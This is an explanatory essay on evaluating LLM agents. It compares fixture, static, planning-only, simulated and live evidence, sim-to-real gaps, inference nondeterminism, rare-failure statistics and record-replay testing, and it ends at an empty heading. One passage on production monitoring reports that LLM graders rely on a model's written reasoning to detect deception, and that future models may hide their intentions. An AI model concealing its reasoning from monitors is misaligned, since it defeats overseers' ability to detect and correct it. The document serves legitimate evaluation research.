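# Fixture, static, simulated and planning-only evaluation evidence compared with live model behaviour

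## The five kinds of evidence and what each one runs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and sort financial records. They test them before release and again whenever they change the model or the code around it. Much of this testing takes place outside the agent's real job. A tester can give the agent recorded replies, read its code, judge a plan that the model writes, or put the model in a simulated workplace. These methods are all cheaper and safer than trying an untested agent on real customers, but each leaves out some part of the real job.

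According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), realistic test environments tend to cost more and carry more risk, while simple, controlled ones are usually less representative of an agent's final performance. Software engineers face the same trade-off in ordinary testing. Developers often start with mock interfaces and move towards live deployment as they come to trust the agent.

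### A refund agent

For example, a customer-service agent might have two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4821 arrived broken. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, puts this message into a prompt with the company's instructions and sends it to the model. The model requests a lookup of order 4821. The harness runs the lookup and passes back the result, a lamp at 39 dollars. The model then requests a refund and fills in the amount, the harness runs the refund tool, and the model writes a closing message to the customer.

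The refund amount is usually 39 but sometimes 4821. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lists a refund of this sort among six test incidents (the lamp and the sums are invented).

The company loses money only if the model writes the wrong refund amount and the refund tool pays it without comparing it to the price of the order. A developer can fix the tool and leave the model as mistaken as before. The fix can also be partial. A 100-dollar cap would block a refund of 4,821 dollars, but if the lamp were in order 87 and the model made the same mistake, the tool would still pay 87 dollars for a lamp that cost 39. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a refund test with the same limit of 100, and that check alone would let the smaller error pass.

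A boundary is any point where the harness calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision, such as whether to hand the case to a human. The lamp conversation has five boundaries, of which three are model calls and two are tool calls. Two runs of the same agent can diverge at a boundary, whereas the code between boundaries always does the same thing with the same input. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, the refund agent can end with a message about 39 dollars while the ledger shows 4,821.

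### What runs in each kind of test

The five kinds of evidence differ in whether the test calls the model, whether it runs the tools, whether customers, databases and websites react to what the agent does, and whether the effects are real.

| Kind of evidence | Calls the model? | Runs the tools? | Surroundings react? | Real effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixture | No, if every response comes from storage | No, unless the tester leaves a chosen tool running | No | No |
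| Static | No | No | No | No |
| Planning-only | Yes, to write the plan | No | No | No |
| Simulated | Yes | Imitations, or real code on dummy data | Yes, as the simulator makes them | No |
| Live | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fixture is a stored input or response that a test uses in place of a fresh one. Replay means running a test with stored responses at some or all boundaries, and a stub is a simpler stand-in that returns the same answer whatever the harness sends. If a tester feeds the model's recorded request for 4,821 dollars to a repaired refund tool, the result shows whether the repair blocks that payment, but not how often the model would make the request again.

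Static analysis examines code, configuration or written instructions without running the system. It gets the same four answers in the table as a pure fixture test, but a fixture test runs the harness, while static analysis runs nothing. A reviewer or a scanning program can learn from the code that the refund tool accepts any amount, but not whether the model ever sends a bad one.

Planning-only evidence is a judgement of the plan or intention that a model states before it acts. The refund agent may write that it will look up the order and refund the price the customer paid. That plan is correct, but the model later confuses the price with the order number when it fills in the amount. A test of the plan would catch this error only if the confusion already appeared in the plan's wording.

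In a simulation, the tester calls the model but imitates its tools, environment or users. For example, a tester could use a few hundred simulated customers with dummy orders to measure the rate of wrong refunds without paying out any money. The rate may differ for real customers, who may describe their orders less clearly.

Live evidence records what the model does when its actions affect real systems and users. For the refund agent, it gives the error rate the company wants to know, but every error it counts has cost the company money.

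A live model call is any fresh call to the model, whatever surrounds it. Planning-only tests and simulations both make live model calls, but they don't show live model behaviour, because nothing the model does in them reaches a real customer or ledger.

### Mixed tests and their labels

Few tests provide only one kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called "Deployment Simulation", though the name doesn't specify which part is simulated. The method starts from recent real conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write a fresh one. For coding agents, another model makes up the tool results, with read-only access to some real resources to keep them plausible. So the conversation is a fixture, the model call is live and the tools are simulated.

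τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, mixes things differently. A language model plays the customer, while the agent uses tools that change a dummy database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the imitation customer with 451 recruited people and kept the agent, the tasks and the automatic scoring as they were. This makes one part of the test much more real. But the participants played a role from written instructions, and none of them was waiting for an actual refund.

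The field's usual terms do not separate these kinds of evidence. Mohammadi and colleagues use "online" evaluation to cover reactive simulation, human participants and the monitoring of live systems, so a reader cannot tell from the word whether real money moved. "Replay" has at least two meanings. Chawla and Koul use it for serving stored outputs from a recording, whereas Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses it for any repeated run under a stated configuration, including runs that call the tools again.

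That difference changes what a result means. If the refund agent looks up order 4821 on Monday and again on Friday, and somebody has corrected the price in between, the refund may change because of the data rather than the model. Freezing the lookup's response removes that doubt, but Khatchadourian points out that a canned list of responses is not enough if the agent asks different questions the second time. If a new version of the model checks the customer's history first, the recording contains no response to that request, and the tester needs a rule for what happens next. Khatchadourian concludes that an evaluation must state which conditions it holds fixed. For the refund agent, a usable label would be something like "recorded customer message, fresh call to the new model, simulated order lookup, real refund tool on a test account". The label is clumsy, but it lets a reader work out what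 the test could have caught.

### The gap as a number

Where a test produces a score, its distance from real use is a simple subtraction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take the definition over from robotics and control:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action. For an agent, this is the model together with its harness. $\psi_s$ is the system's score in simulation and $\psi_r$ is its score on the same metric in the real environment. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the environment responds and what counts as success. The same subtraction works for any test setting, simulated or not, that yields a comparable score.

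Suppose the refund agent pays the right amount in 184 of 200 simulated conversations (92%) and in 166 of 200 real ones (83%). Then $G$ is +9 percentage points, and the simulation flatters the agent. Both scores are estimates from samples, however. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{200} + \frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{200}} \approx 0.033,$$

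which puts the 95% interval at roughly 3 to 15 points. With 20 conversations on each side and the same percentages, the interval would comfortably include zero.

Published gaps can be larger than this. The agent that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human participants and 77.8% with the most favourable simulated users, a gap of 14.2 points. That gap is specific to those simulators. Most of the general-purpose models that played the customer raised the agent's score above the human baseline, but by different amounts.

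The sign of $G$ can also change between groups of tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent model, GPT-4o, on retail tasks from the same benchmark and grouped the tasks by difficulty. On the hardest group, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States, so $G$ is −30.8 points. On a moderately difficult group, it scored 60% in simulation and 39.0% with people, so $G$ is +21.0 points. The average of these two gaps is about −5 points, which looks like decent agreement even though the gap in each group is more than 20 points.

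Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty by the agent's success in five simulated runs, so the hardest group contains the tasks that the agent failed all five times. A few of those failures were probably bad luck, and new simulated runs would likely have scored somewhat above zero. Such luck explains much less of the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

The formula requires the same system and the same metric on both sides, and either condition is easy to break without noticing. If the test harness gives the refund agent a cleaner prompt than the production harness does, the two scores belong to different systems. Changing the metric can distort the comparison even more. Zhou and colleagues compared τ-bench's automatic pass-or-fail results with the verdicts of the people who had held the conversations. Those people counted 70.6% of the automatic failures as successes, and a third of the automatic passes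 as unsuccessful or only partly successful. If a company scored simulated refunds by the ledger and real ones by customer satisfaction, the difference between the two scores would not be $G$.

Estimating $G$ also requires measuring both sides. OpenAI can do this for its conversation method because it repeats the measurement on real traffic after release. Before release, the gap for the new model is unknown, and the developer has to assume that it will resemble the gap for an earlier one. Very rare failures are hard to assess even with both measurements. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If neither sample contains a given failure, the subtraction gives zero, which is very little evidence of how often the failure happens.

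The formula can't be applied directly to static evidence, because a finding such as "The refund tool does not check the amount" has no score. One could instead measure what share of the agent's real faults a code review found, but that requires a list of the real faults, and much of that list has to come from live use.

### Repeatability and validity

A test is repeatable if running it again under the same conditions gives the same result. It is valid for predicting live behaviour if its result leads to the right conclusion about real use. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, borrows the distinction from psychological measurement, where predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance outside the test.

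A test can easily be repeatable without being valid. If every boundary of the refund agent is stubbed, the recorded payment of 4,821 dollars comes back on every run, whether or not a developer has repaired the refund tool, because the tool's code never executes. Chawla and Koul built this kind of test as a baseline, and it gave the same verdict on faulty and repaired code. Caban cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing, which is highly repeatable behaviour, passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Agreement among human or automated graders does not solve the problem, because if they all read conversations with the same unrealistic simulated customer, they can agree perfectly about conversations that misrepresent real ones.

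A random sample of live use gives valid results that are not exactly repeatable. If the refund agent errs in 5% of real conversations, one random batch of 100 may contain three wrong refunds and the next may contain seven. A developer who treated every rise as a new fault would waste a lot of time. Both batches still give fair estimates of the true rate, and pooling more batches brings the estimate closer to it.

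How repeatable an agent appears also depends on what the tester compares. In one set of runs by Khatchadourian, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. The recorded decision matched across all three runs in 84% of cases, but the order of tool calls matched in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one had called the tool that escalates the problem to a human. The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not read a decision from the model's answer, and the logs do not separate those defaults from real decisions. With the refund agent, three identical payments of 39 dollars could likewise include a run in which the model never looked up the order.

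## Live runs: variation, rare failures and change over time

Live behaviour is the standard for judging the other kinds of evidence, but a live error rate is itself a measurement. It depends on sampling chance, how the provider serves the model, which users the agent interacts with and when.

### Test calls, limited releases and full production

Developers use "live" to mean quite different things. A developer might send the lamp message 300 times to the real model, connected to a dummy refund tool. These live model calls show how much the model's answer to that message varies, but not what the model does with messages the developer never thought of.

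In a limited release, the agent handles a small share of real conversations, perhaps 2%, and the refunds are real too. If the company starts with volunteers or with one country, those customers' requests may be easier than everyone else's. Full production removes that selection and adds many more conversations. It also runs long enough to include the January returns season and a change in the format of order numbers.

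A model can therefore show no failures in a limited release and still fail after full release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. First, the test messages may differ from those the model receives later. Data from a beta test can partly fix this, but not if usage changes afterwards. Second, a model that handles billions of messages has far more chances to fail, even if the messages are of exactly the same kind as those in the test.

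### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $y_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

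$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose the refund agent is filling in the amount and has only two possible tokens, "39" with a score of 5 and "4821" with a score of 2. At temperature 1, it writes the wrong amount, "4821", about once in 21 attempts, and at temperature 0.5, about once in 400. The formula is undefined at temperature zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead, a method called greedy decoding. The agent should then write "39" every time.

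This makes temperature zero attractive for testing, but results at zero may not reflect how an agent performs at another temperature in production. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents at zero and at higher temperatures. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, so testing it at zero would have underestimated it by 11 points. For another model, Devstral-2, the setting made no clear difference (63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at zero).

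Setting the temperature to zero does not ensure repeatable results. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed and ran each model on every set ten times. On some sets, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

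Agreement between runs on individual questions was often worse than the overall scores suggest. On 100 college mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's median score was 69%. It got 44% of the questions right in all ten runs and 88% right in at least one. Its ten answers agreed on half of the questions, but the full text of its ten responses was not identical for any question. On an easier set of logic puzzles, the answers agreed on 99.6% of questions and the full text was identical on 36.8%.

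These are old models, and Atil and colleagues reached them through hosted services, so they could only guess at why the output varied. One clue is that the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, gave the same output every time when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations.

### Rounding on a shared server

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a more complete explanation. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.

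A model's token scores come from very large numbers of such sums. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one ranks first. Users can't control how busy the server is, and they usually can't see it either.

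Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab replaced the calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

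Both birthplaces are correct. The experiment measured differences in text, many of which have no practical effect, but near-ties can also occur where a different choice would matter.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, varying the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the batch size. In one example of a near-tie, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups, which is equivalent to fewer than three problems. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation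 was about 1 point.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the way a GPU schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, and I expect engineers to find its evidence more convincing. It ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and got exactly the same result each time, but changing the batch size changed the result.

The results of Yuan and colleagues fit either account, because they changed the batch size and the hardware rather than repeating identical runs.

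Developers can make a model's output repeatable, but the model then runs more slowly. On a smaller model, the lab's fixed-order routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% in its own serving software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the guarantee of repeatability holds only on one type of GPU. A company that rents a hosted model also depends on its provider, which may update the model or replace the routines without notice.

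### How small differences grow

An agent feeds each output back into its next prompt, so one changed word can alter everything after it. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going differently from an earlier run. The chance that $k$ steps all go the same way is then $0.99^k$, which is 97% for the three model calls in the lamp conversation and 37% for 100 steps. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, and it counts every difference, including those that lead to the same result.

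Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solution. They ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on each problem, which gave 60,000 trajectories. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. With DeepSWE-preview on the simpler harness, temperature zero delayed the median split only slightly, from token 5 at the recommended temperature to token 56.

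In one example at temperature zero, the agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem. The runs also differed in many later words, so the example doesn't prove that the change at token 94 decided the outcome. It does show that live runs with the same input and settings can either fail or succeed.

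Each of the 12 combinations had ten overall scores, and the gap between the best and worst ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results on individual problems varied much more. DeepSWE-preview on the other harness solved 34.4% of problems in an average run. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, which is plausible, but they did not test this by varying task length.

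Live tools also add variation. Chawla and Koul note that retries and routing can change how many times a step runs, so a second attempt at a failed conversation may have a different number of boundaries.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 conversations without a wrong refund. If its true error rate is $p$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean runs leave reasonably open:

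$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 runs, the bound is 1%. An agent that errs in 1% of conversations would still complete 300 without an error about one time in 20. If the company handles 50,000 conversations a month, 300 clean runs are consistent with almost 500 wrong refunds a month.

The same formula gives the number of messages needed to see a rare behaviour at all. A behaviour that occurs on average once in 200,000 messages, the limit of OpenAI's method, has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 600,000 messages.

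Observing a behaviour once gives only a rough idea of how often it happens. One case in 600,000 messages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 24 million to 1 in 108,000. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, a company would need around 100 cases, which for this behaviour means 20 million messages.

These figures assume independent draws from the conversations the company cares about. If the developer runs the lamp message 300 times, the 1% bound applies only to that message. The agent might still fail half the time for customers with two-digit order numbers, which look more like prices.

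Jones and colleagues describe this unevenness by giving each query its own probability $p_i$ of producing the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is then

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each query's probability of a bad answer, $p_i$, were one in a million, a beta test of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, and a million queries would have a 63% chance. In practice, a few queries often account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues use this pattern to forecast failures that a small test has not yet produced. They estimate each query's probability of a bad answer, either from many repeated answers or from the model's token probabilities. A query that goes wrong once in 50 attempts is a warning, even if its first answer was fine.

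The forecasting method converts each query's probability, $p$, to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extends it to a larger number of queries. It used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

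This is much better than treating a test with no failures as proof of safety. But the large sets came from the same query generator as the small ones, and real users can ask things that no generator produced.

### Variation within one deployment

Even a very large live sample describes only the period it comes from. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked types of misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's method from June 2026. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

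The order reversed above the 75th percentile, where the biggest shifts came with new models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, while the rate of unsafe answers about self-harm barely changed (5.6 and 5.5).

Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and made other adjustments while the models were in use. Some of the variation within a deployment may therefore come from these changes rather than from changes in what users asked. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period.

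Chance probably explains part of the variation too. The paper's GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs 5.6 times per 100,000 conversations would appear less than once a week on average. Its measured rate could easily go from zero to several times the average even if neither the model nor its users changed.

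A simple before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence for the refund agent. If the company switches models on 1 January and wrong refunds rise, the cause could be the new model or the increase in returns after Christmas. Randomly assigning customers to the old and new models during the same weeks avoids this problem. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, takes a similar precaution on a small scale by running competing methods on the same day, in case the provider changes the model overnight.

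### The limits of production monitoring

A developer can study the log of a production conversation in detail, but can't rerun the conversation with only one thing changed. For example, if the agent had asked a customer for a photograph of a broken lamp, the customer would have written something else, and the log does not contain that reply. The order database has also changed since the conversation.

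Live evidence is also a bad way to learn about serious harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes important files in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes 30,000 tasks without a deletion, but this agent would cause three deletions on average in that many tasks. A slower release would spread the deletions over more weeks without reducing their number. Williams and colleagues likewise object to letting an unreleased model act on live systems, because the evaluation could cause the damage it was supposed to predict.

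A million conversations are too many for people to read, so OpenAI uses a language model as a grader to label them. Even a good grader can greatly distort the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose 10 of 100,000 replies are bad, and the grader catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 replies, of which about 100 are false alarms. Human reviewers can check the flagged replies and remove most of the false alarms, but they will not see the failures that the grader missed. Missed failures also weaken the upper bound that clean runs place on the failure rate. If a grader catches only half of the wrong refunds, 300 apparently clean conversations put the rate below 2% rather than below 1%.

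Deception is especially hard to count because the grader often relies on the model's written reasoning to reveal what the model intended. Williams and colleagues say that this generally works today, but that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

The logs can have gaps as well. The ChatGPT data in their study excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The rates describe only the remaining conversations, and people may well behave differently in a temporary chat. Outsiders can rarely check any of this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private and laboratories usually cannot share them.

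## Recorded fixtures: tests that replay earlier calls

A production log can preserve a run that went wrong, which is often hard to reproduce any other way, though it can't show what a customer would have replied to a different message. *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a developer who resends the prompt behind a damaging action to the same model and sees it work every time. If the refund agent writes 4821 instead of 39 about once in 21 attempts, a developer needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error again, while a recording reproduces it on every run.

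### From a live call to a stored answer

Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a typical set-up. cagent, since renamed Docker Agent, is a tool for building and running agents. With the `--record` option, it sends every model request through a proxy, which forwards the request to the provider and saves both the request and the response in a file called a cassette. In a later run with the `--fake` option, the proxy returns the saved responses without contacting the provider. This run takes milliseconds, costs nothing and needs no access key.

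For the lamp conversation, such a cassette would hold the three model calls. If a recorder captures only model calls, the tools still run during replay, so the refund tool would need a test account. Other recorders store the tool results too. One package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, never runs a tool during replay, so replaying a run that issued a refund does not issue another.

Recordings can contain secrets. Before saving, cagent deletes the headers that carry access keys, and Docker considers the cassette safe to store alongside the code. But deleting headers doesn't remove the customer's message, which is in the request body and may include a name or home address. Chronicle, the recording tool that Chawla and Koul built, redacts secrets and volatile values before saving but keeps the data's structure, which the tests depend on.

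During replay, the software has to match each new request to a stored one, and an exact comparison is too strict. For example, OpenAI attaches a random ID to each tool call, so two requests in the same conversation can differ only in that ID. cagent normalises these IDs before comparing requests. Its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *fake* (2026), shows that the comparison also includes the request body, which contains the prompt. Test code on git.secluded.site allows for differences in the order of a request's fields, which are also harmless.

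A loose comparison can replay an old answer to a changed request. According to Tessl's *request matching*, a guide to the Python library vcrpy, the library's default rule compares the type of request and the web address but ignores the body. Calls to one model usually go to the same address whatever the prompt, so a developer could rewrite the refund agent's instructions, receive the old answer and see no error.

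Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation of a tool that coordinates agents, describes a much stricter rule. Bernstein computes a fingerprint from the model's name, prompt, provider, temperature and maximum answer length, so a prompt recorded at temperature 0.7 does not match the same prompt at zero. The drawback is that every small edit to a prompt breaks the match. Glama's *HTTP Cassette Testing*, a maintenance guide for one software project, describes a compromise. The project compares exact fingerprints for most models but uses a looser rule for OpenAI's o3 models because the prompts it sends them change often.

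Once Bernstein finds a match, it returns the stored answer. If an agent asked the same question twice during recording and got different answers, Bernstein returns them in the order it recorded them. A third request causes an error, because the recording has only two answers.

If there is no match, Bernstein stops the run instead of calling the live model. This strictness matters most in continuous integration (CI), where automated tests run on every code change before it is accepted. If a missing answer silently triggered a live call, the test would vary from run to run, and the developer might blame the latest code change. Bernstein has a setting that allows such live calls, but its documentation advises against using it throughout CI.

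### What full replay can test

Full replay returns a stored answer at every boundary, but the code between the boundaries still runs, including the code that builds prompts, reads the model's output and chooses which tool to call. Suppose a developer changes the refund agent to accept amounts with a decimal comma, and the new code misreads "39.00" as 3,900. A replay of a successful conversation catches this error. The model's stored answer still contains "39.00", but the harness now passes 3,900 to the stand-in for the refund tool, and a check on that argument fails.

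In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services use stored answers to test an agent that helps drivers with their cars. The tests check which tools the agent called and with what arguments, so the same check works whether the driver writes in English or German. The tests ran all but one of the 136 code statements in the parts of the agent that the paper lists, but this figure doesn't measure how well the model chose its actions. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis of faults as a qualitative impression, and say that measuring it properly would need a large study.

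Full replay can't show how the model would respond to a changed prompt. Suppose the developer adds "Never use the order number as the refund amount" to the instructions. With a strict matching rule, the test finds no stored answer for the new prompt and stops. With a loose rule, it returns the old answer, a refund request for 4,821 dollars. Neither result shows whether the new instruction works. Full replay can't test a new model either, because every stored answer came from the old one.

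This limits Docker's suggestion to record a single call to an expensive model and then try a hundred versions of the agent's configuration against the recording for free. That makes sense for settings that never reach the model, but if the versions contain different instructions, the recording can't show how the model would respond to each one. Docker also advises deleting the cassette and recording again when the instructions change "significantly", but it's hard to know which changes are small enough to ignore. In the coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, runs that differed by one word early on could go on to differ greatly.

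A developer has to call the model to learn what it would do. Recorded or scripted answers can still bring the conversation to the point where the test should begin. In one of the BMW tests, scripted answers cover the opening of the conversation and the diagnosis of the car. The driver then asks for winter tyres, and the real model has to find a free appointment and book it. The booking can vary between runs, like any other live model call, so one pass is weak evidence.

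### The refund fault in Chronicle

Chronicle can replay some boundaries and run others live, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay. A developer marks each boundary in the code with a one-line annotation. Each time the agent crosses that boundary, Chronicle saves the input and output, along with details such as the model version. It labels each crossing by name and number, so the first call to the refund tool might be `refund[1]`. The developer can then run any set of crossings live with new code, and Chronicle replays the rest.

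For the refund fault, the recorded model response is a request to pay an amount equal to the order number. The test replays this response, runs the refund tool live and checks whether the tool blocks the payment. Chawla and Koul compared this with a test that makes the same check but stubs every boundary.

| Version of the refund tool | Every boundary stubbed | Refund tool runs live |
|---|---|---|
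| Faulty, with no limit | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed, with a limit | Fails | Passes |
| Harmless edit that keeps the limit | Fails | Passes |

The fully stubbed test never runs the tool, so it would keep failing after the repair, and developers would soon learn to ignore it. Cut-point replay gave the expected results for all six incidents in the benchmark. The other five involve a wrong currency, an email to too many people, a substituted bank account, a deleted production file and a share sale. In the share sale, the tool treated a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares as a request to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

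Chawla and Koul then checked whether the tests could detect damage to the fixes. They made 192 mutants of the six repaired tools, each with one small change, such as a different number or "greater than or equal to" in place of "greater than". A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the intact fix. Cut-point replay killed 51 of the 192, while the tests with every boundary stubbed killed none.

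None of the 141 surviving mutants let the recorded unsafe action, such as a payment, through. Of these, 110 behave the same as the fix on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could kill them. The other 31 change details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label. Cut-point replay killed 51 (62%) of the 82 mutants that change the tool's behaviour on the recorded input.

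The 110 are more worrying for a company than that last result suggests. If a developer accidentally raises the refund limit from 100 to 1,000 dollars, the test still passes because 4,821 is above both limits. One recording tests only one input, so the developer needs a second recording or an invented case to find out where the protection ends.

The fully stubbed test was also easy to beat, because it was certain to score zero. An ordinary unit test that calls the refund tool directly with 4,821 dollars would also separate the faulty code from the fix, but Chawla and Koul did not include one. The advantage of cut-point replay over such a test is that it takes its input from the incident and also runs the code that follows the refund, where the fix may have side effects.

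All of the agents in the benchmark use simulated model calls, in which a simple program returns a fixed answer in place of a language model. Getting identical results from full replay 20 times therefore shows only that the recording software works. Chawla and Koul also constructed the incidents themselves, writing the faults, fixes and checks together. Each incident has only three steps, without the loops and retries that make real failures hard to reproduce. So six successes out of six show that the method works as designed, but not what share of a company's real incidents it could turn into tests.

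Chawla and Koul used a real model to measure how much time recording adds. They made 50 calls to Qwen3.5 4B, a small model, with recording on and 50 with it off. Calls took 91 milliseconds longer on average with recording on, but the 95% interval ran from 59 milliseconds shorter to 241 longer, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chronicle's own work took about 0.02 milliseconds per crossing.

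### Do stand-ins hide real faults?

Programmers often call any stand-in for a real component a "mock". The usual complaint is that a test full of mocks checks the program against the programmer's beliefs about the other components. If the real refund service takes amounts in cents and the mock takes dollars, the test passes but the first real refund is wrong by a factor of 100.

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) measured how often AI coding agents add mocks to tests, using over 1.2 million code changes from 2025 in 2,168 software projects. Among changes that touched test files, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Part of this difference may come from which projects use agents. Within the same projects, the difference was small where agents were very active (medians of 36% for agents and 28% for others) and negligible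 where they were less active (27% and 24%).

The study counted mocks by searching names in the code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". It did not measure whether tests with more mocks miss more faults. Hora and Robbes suggest that such tests may be "less effective at validating real interactions" and leave the question to future research. Chawla and Koul call this a "documented limitation" and cite the paper, but its evidence does not support so strong a claim. The study covers tests for software in general, most of which does not use a language model.

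Even Kohl and colleagues, who favour mocks, warn that a test of how components work together reveals little if all of them are mocks. Developers disagree about what to mock. Hora and Robbes found that the instructions for coding agents in one project, browser-use, prohibit mocks for everything except the language model. The instructions for Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, tell agents to mock outside services and use realistic data.

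Chawla and Koul answer the complaint by using stored responses from a real run and running only the component under test live. This removes two causes of the problem. Nobody has to guess what the refund service returns, because the recording contains a response it gave, and the test runs the changed tool itself instead of a stand-in. However, the real service may have changed since the recording. Hora and Robbes point out that a mock is reliable only while it matches the real component, and the same is true of a recording.

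### When the agent leaves the recorded path

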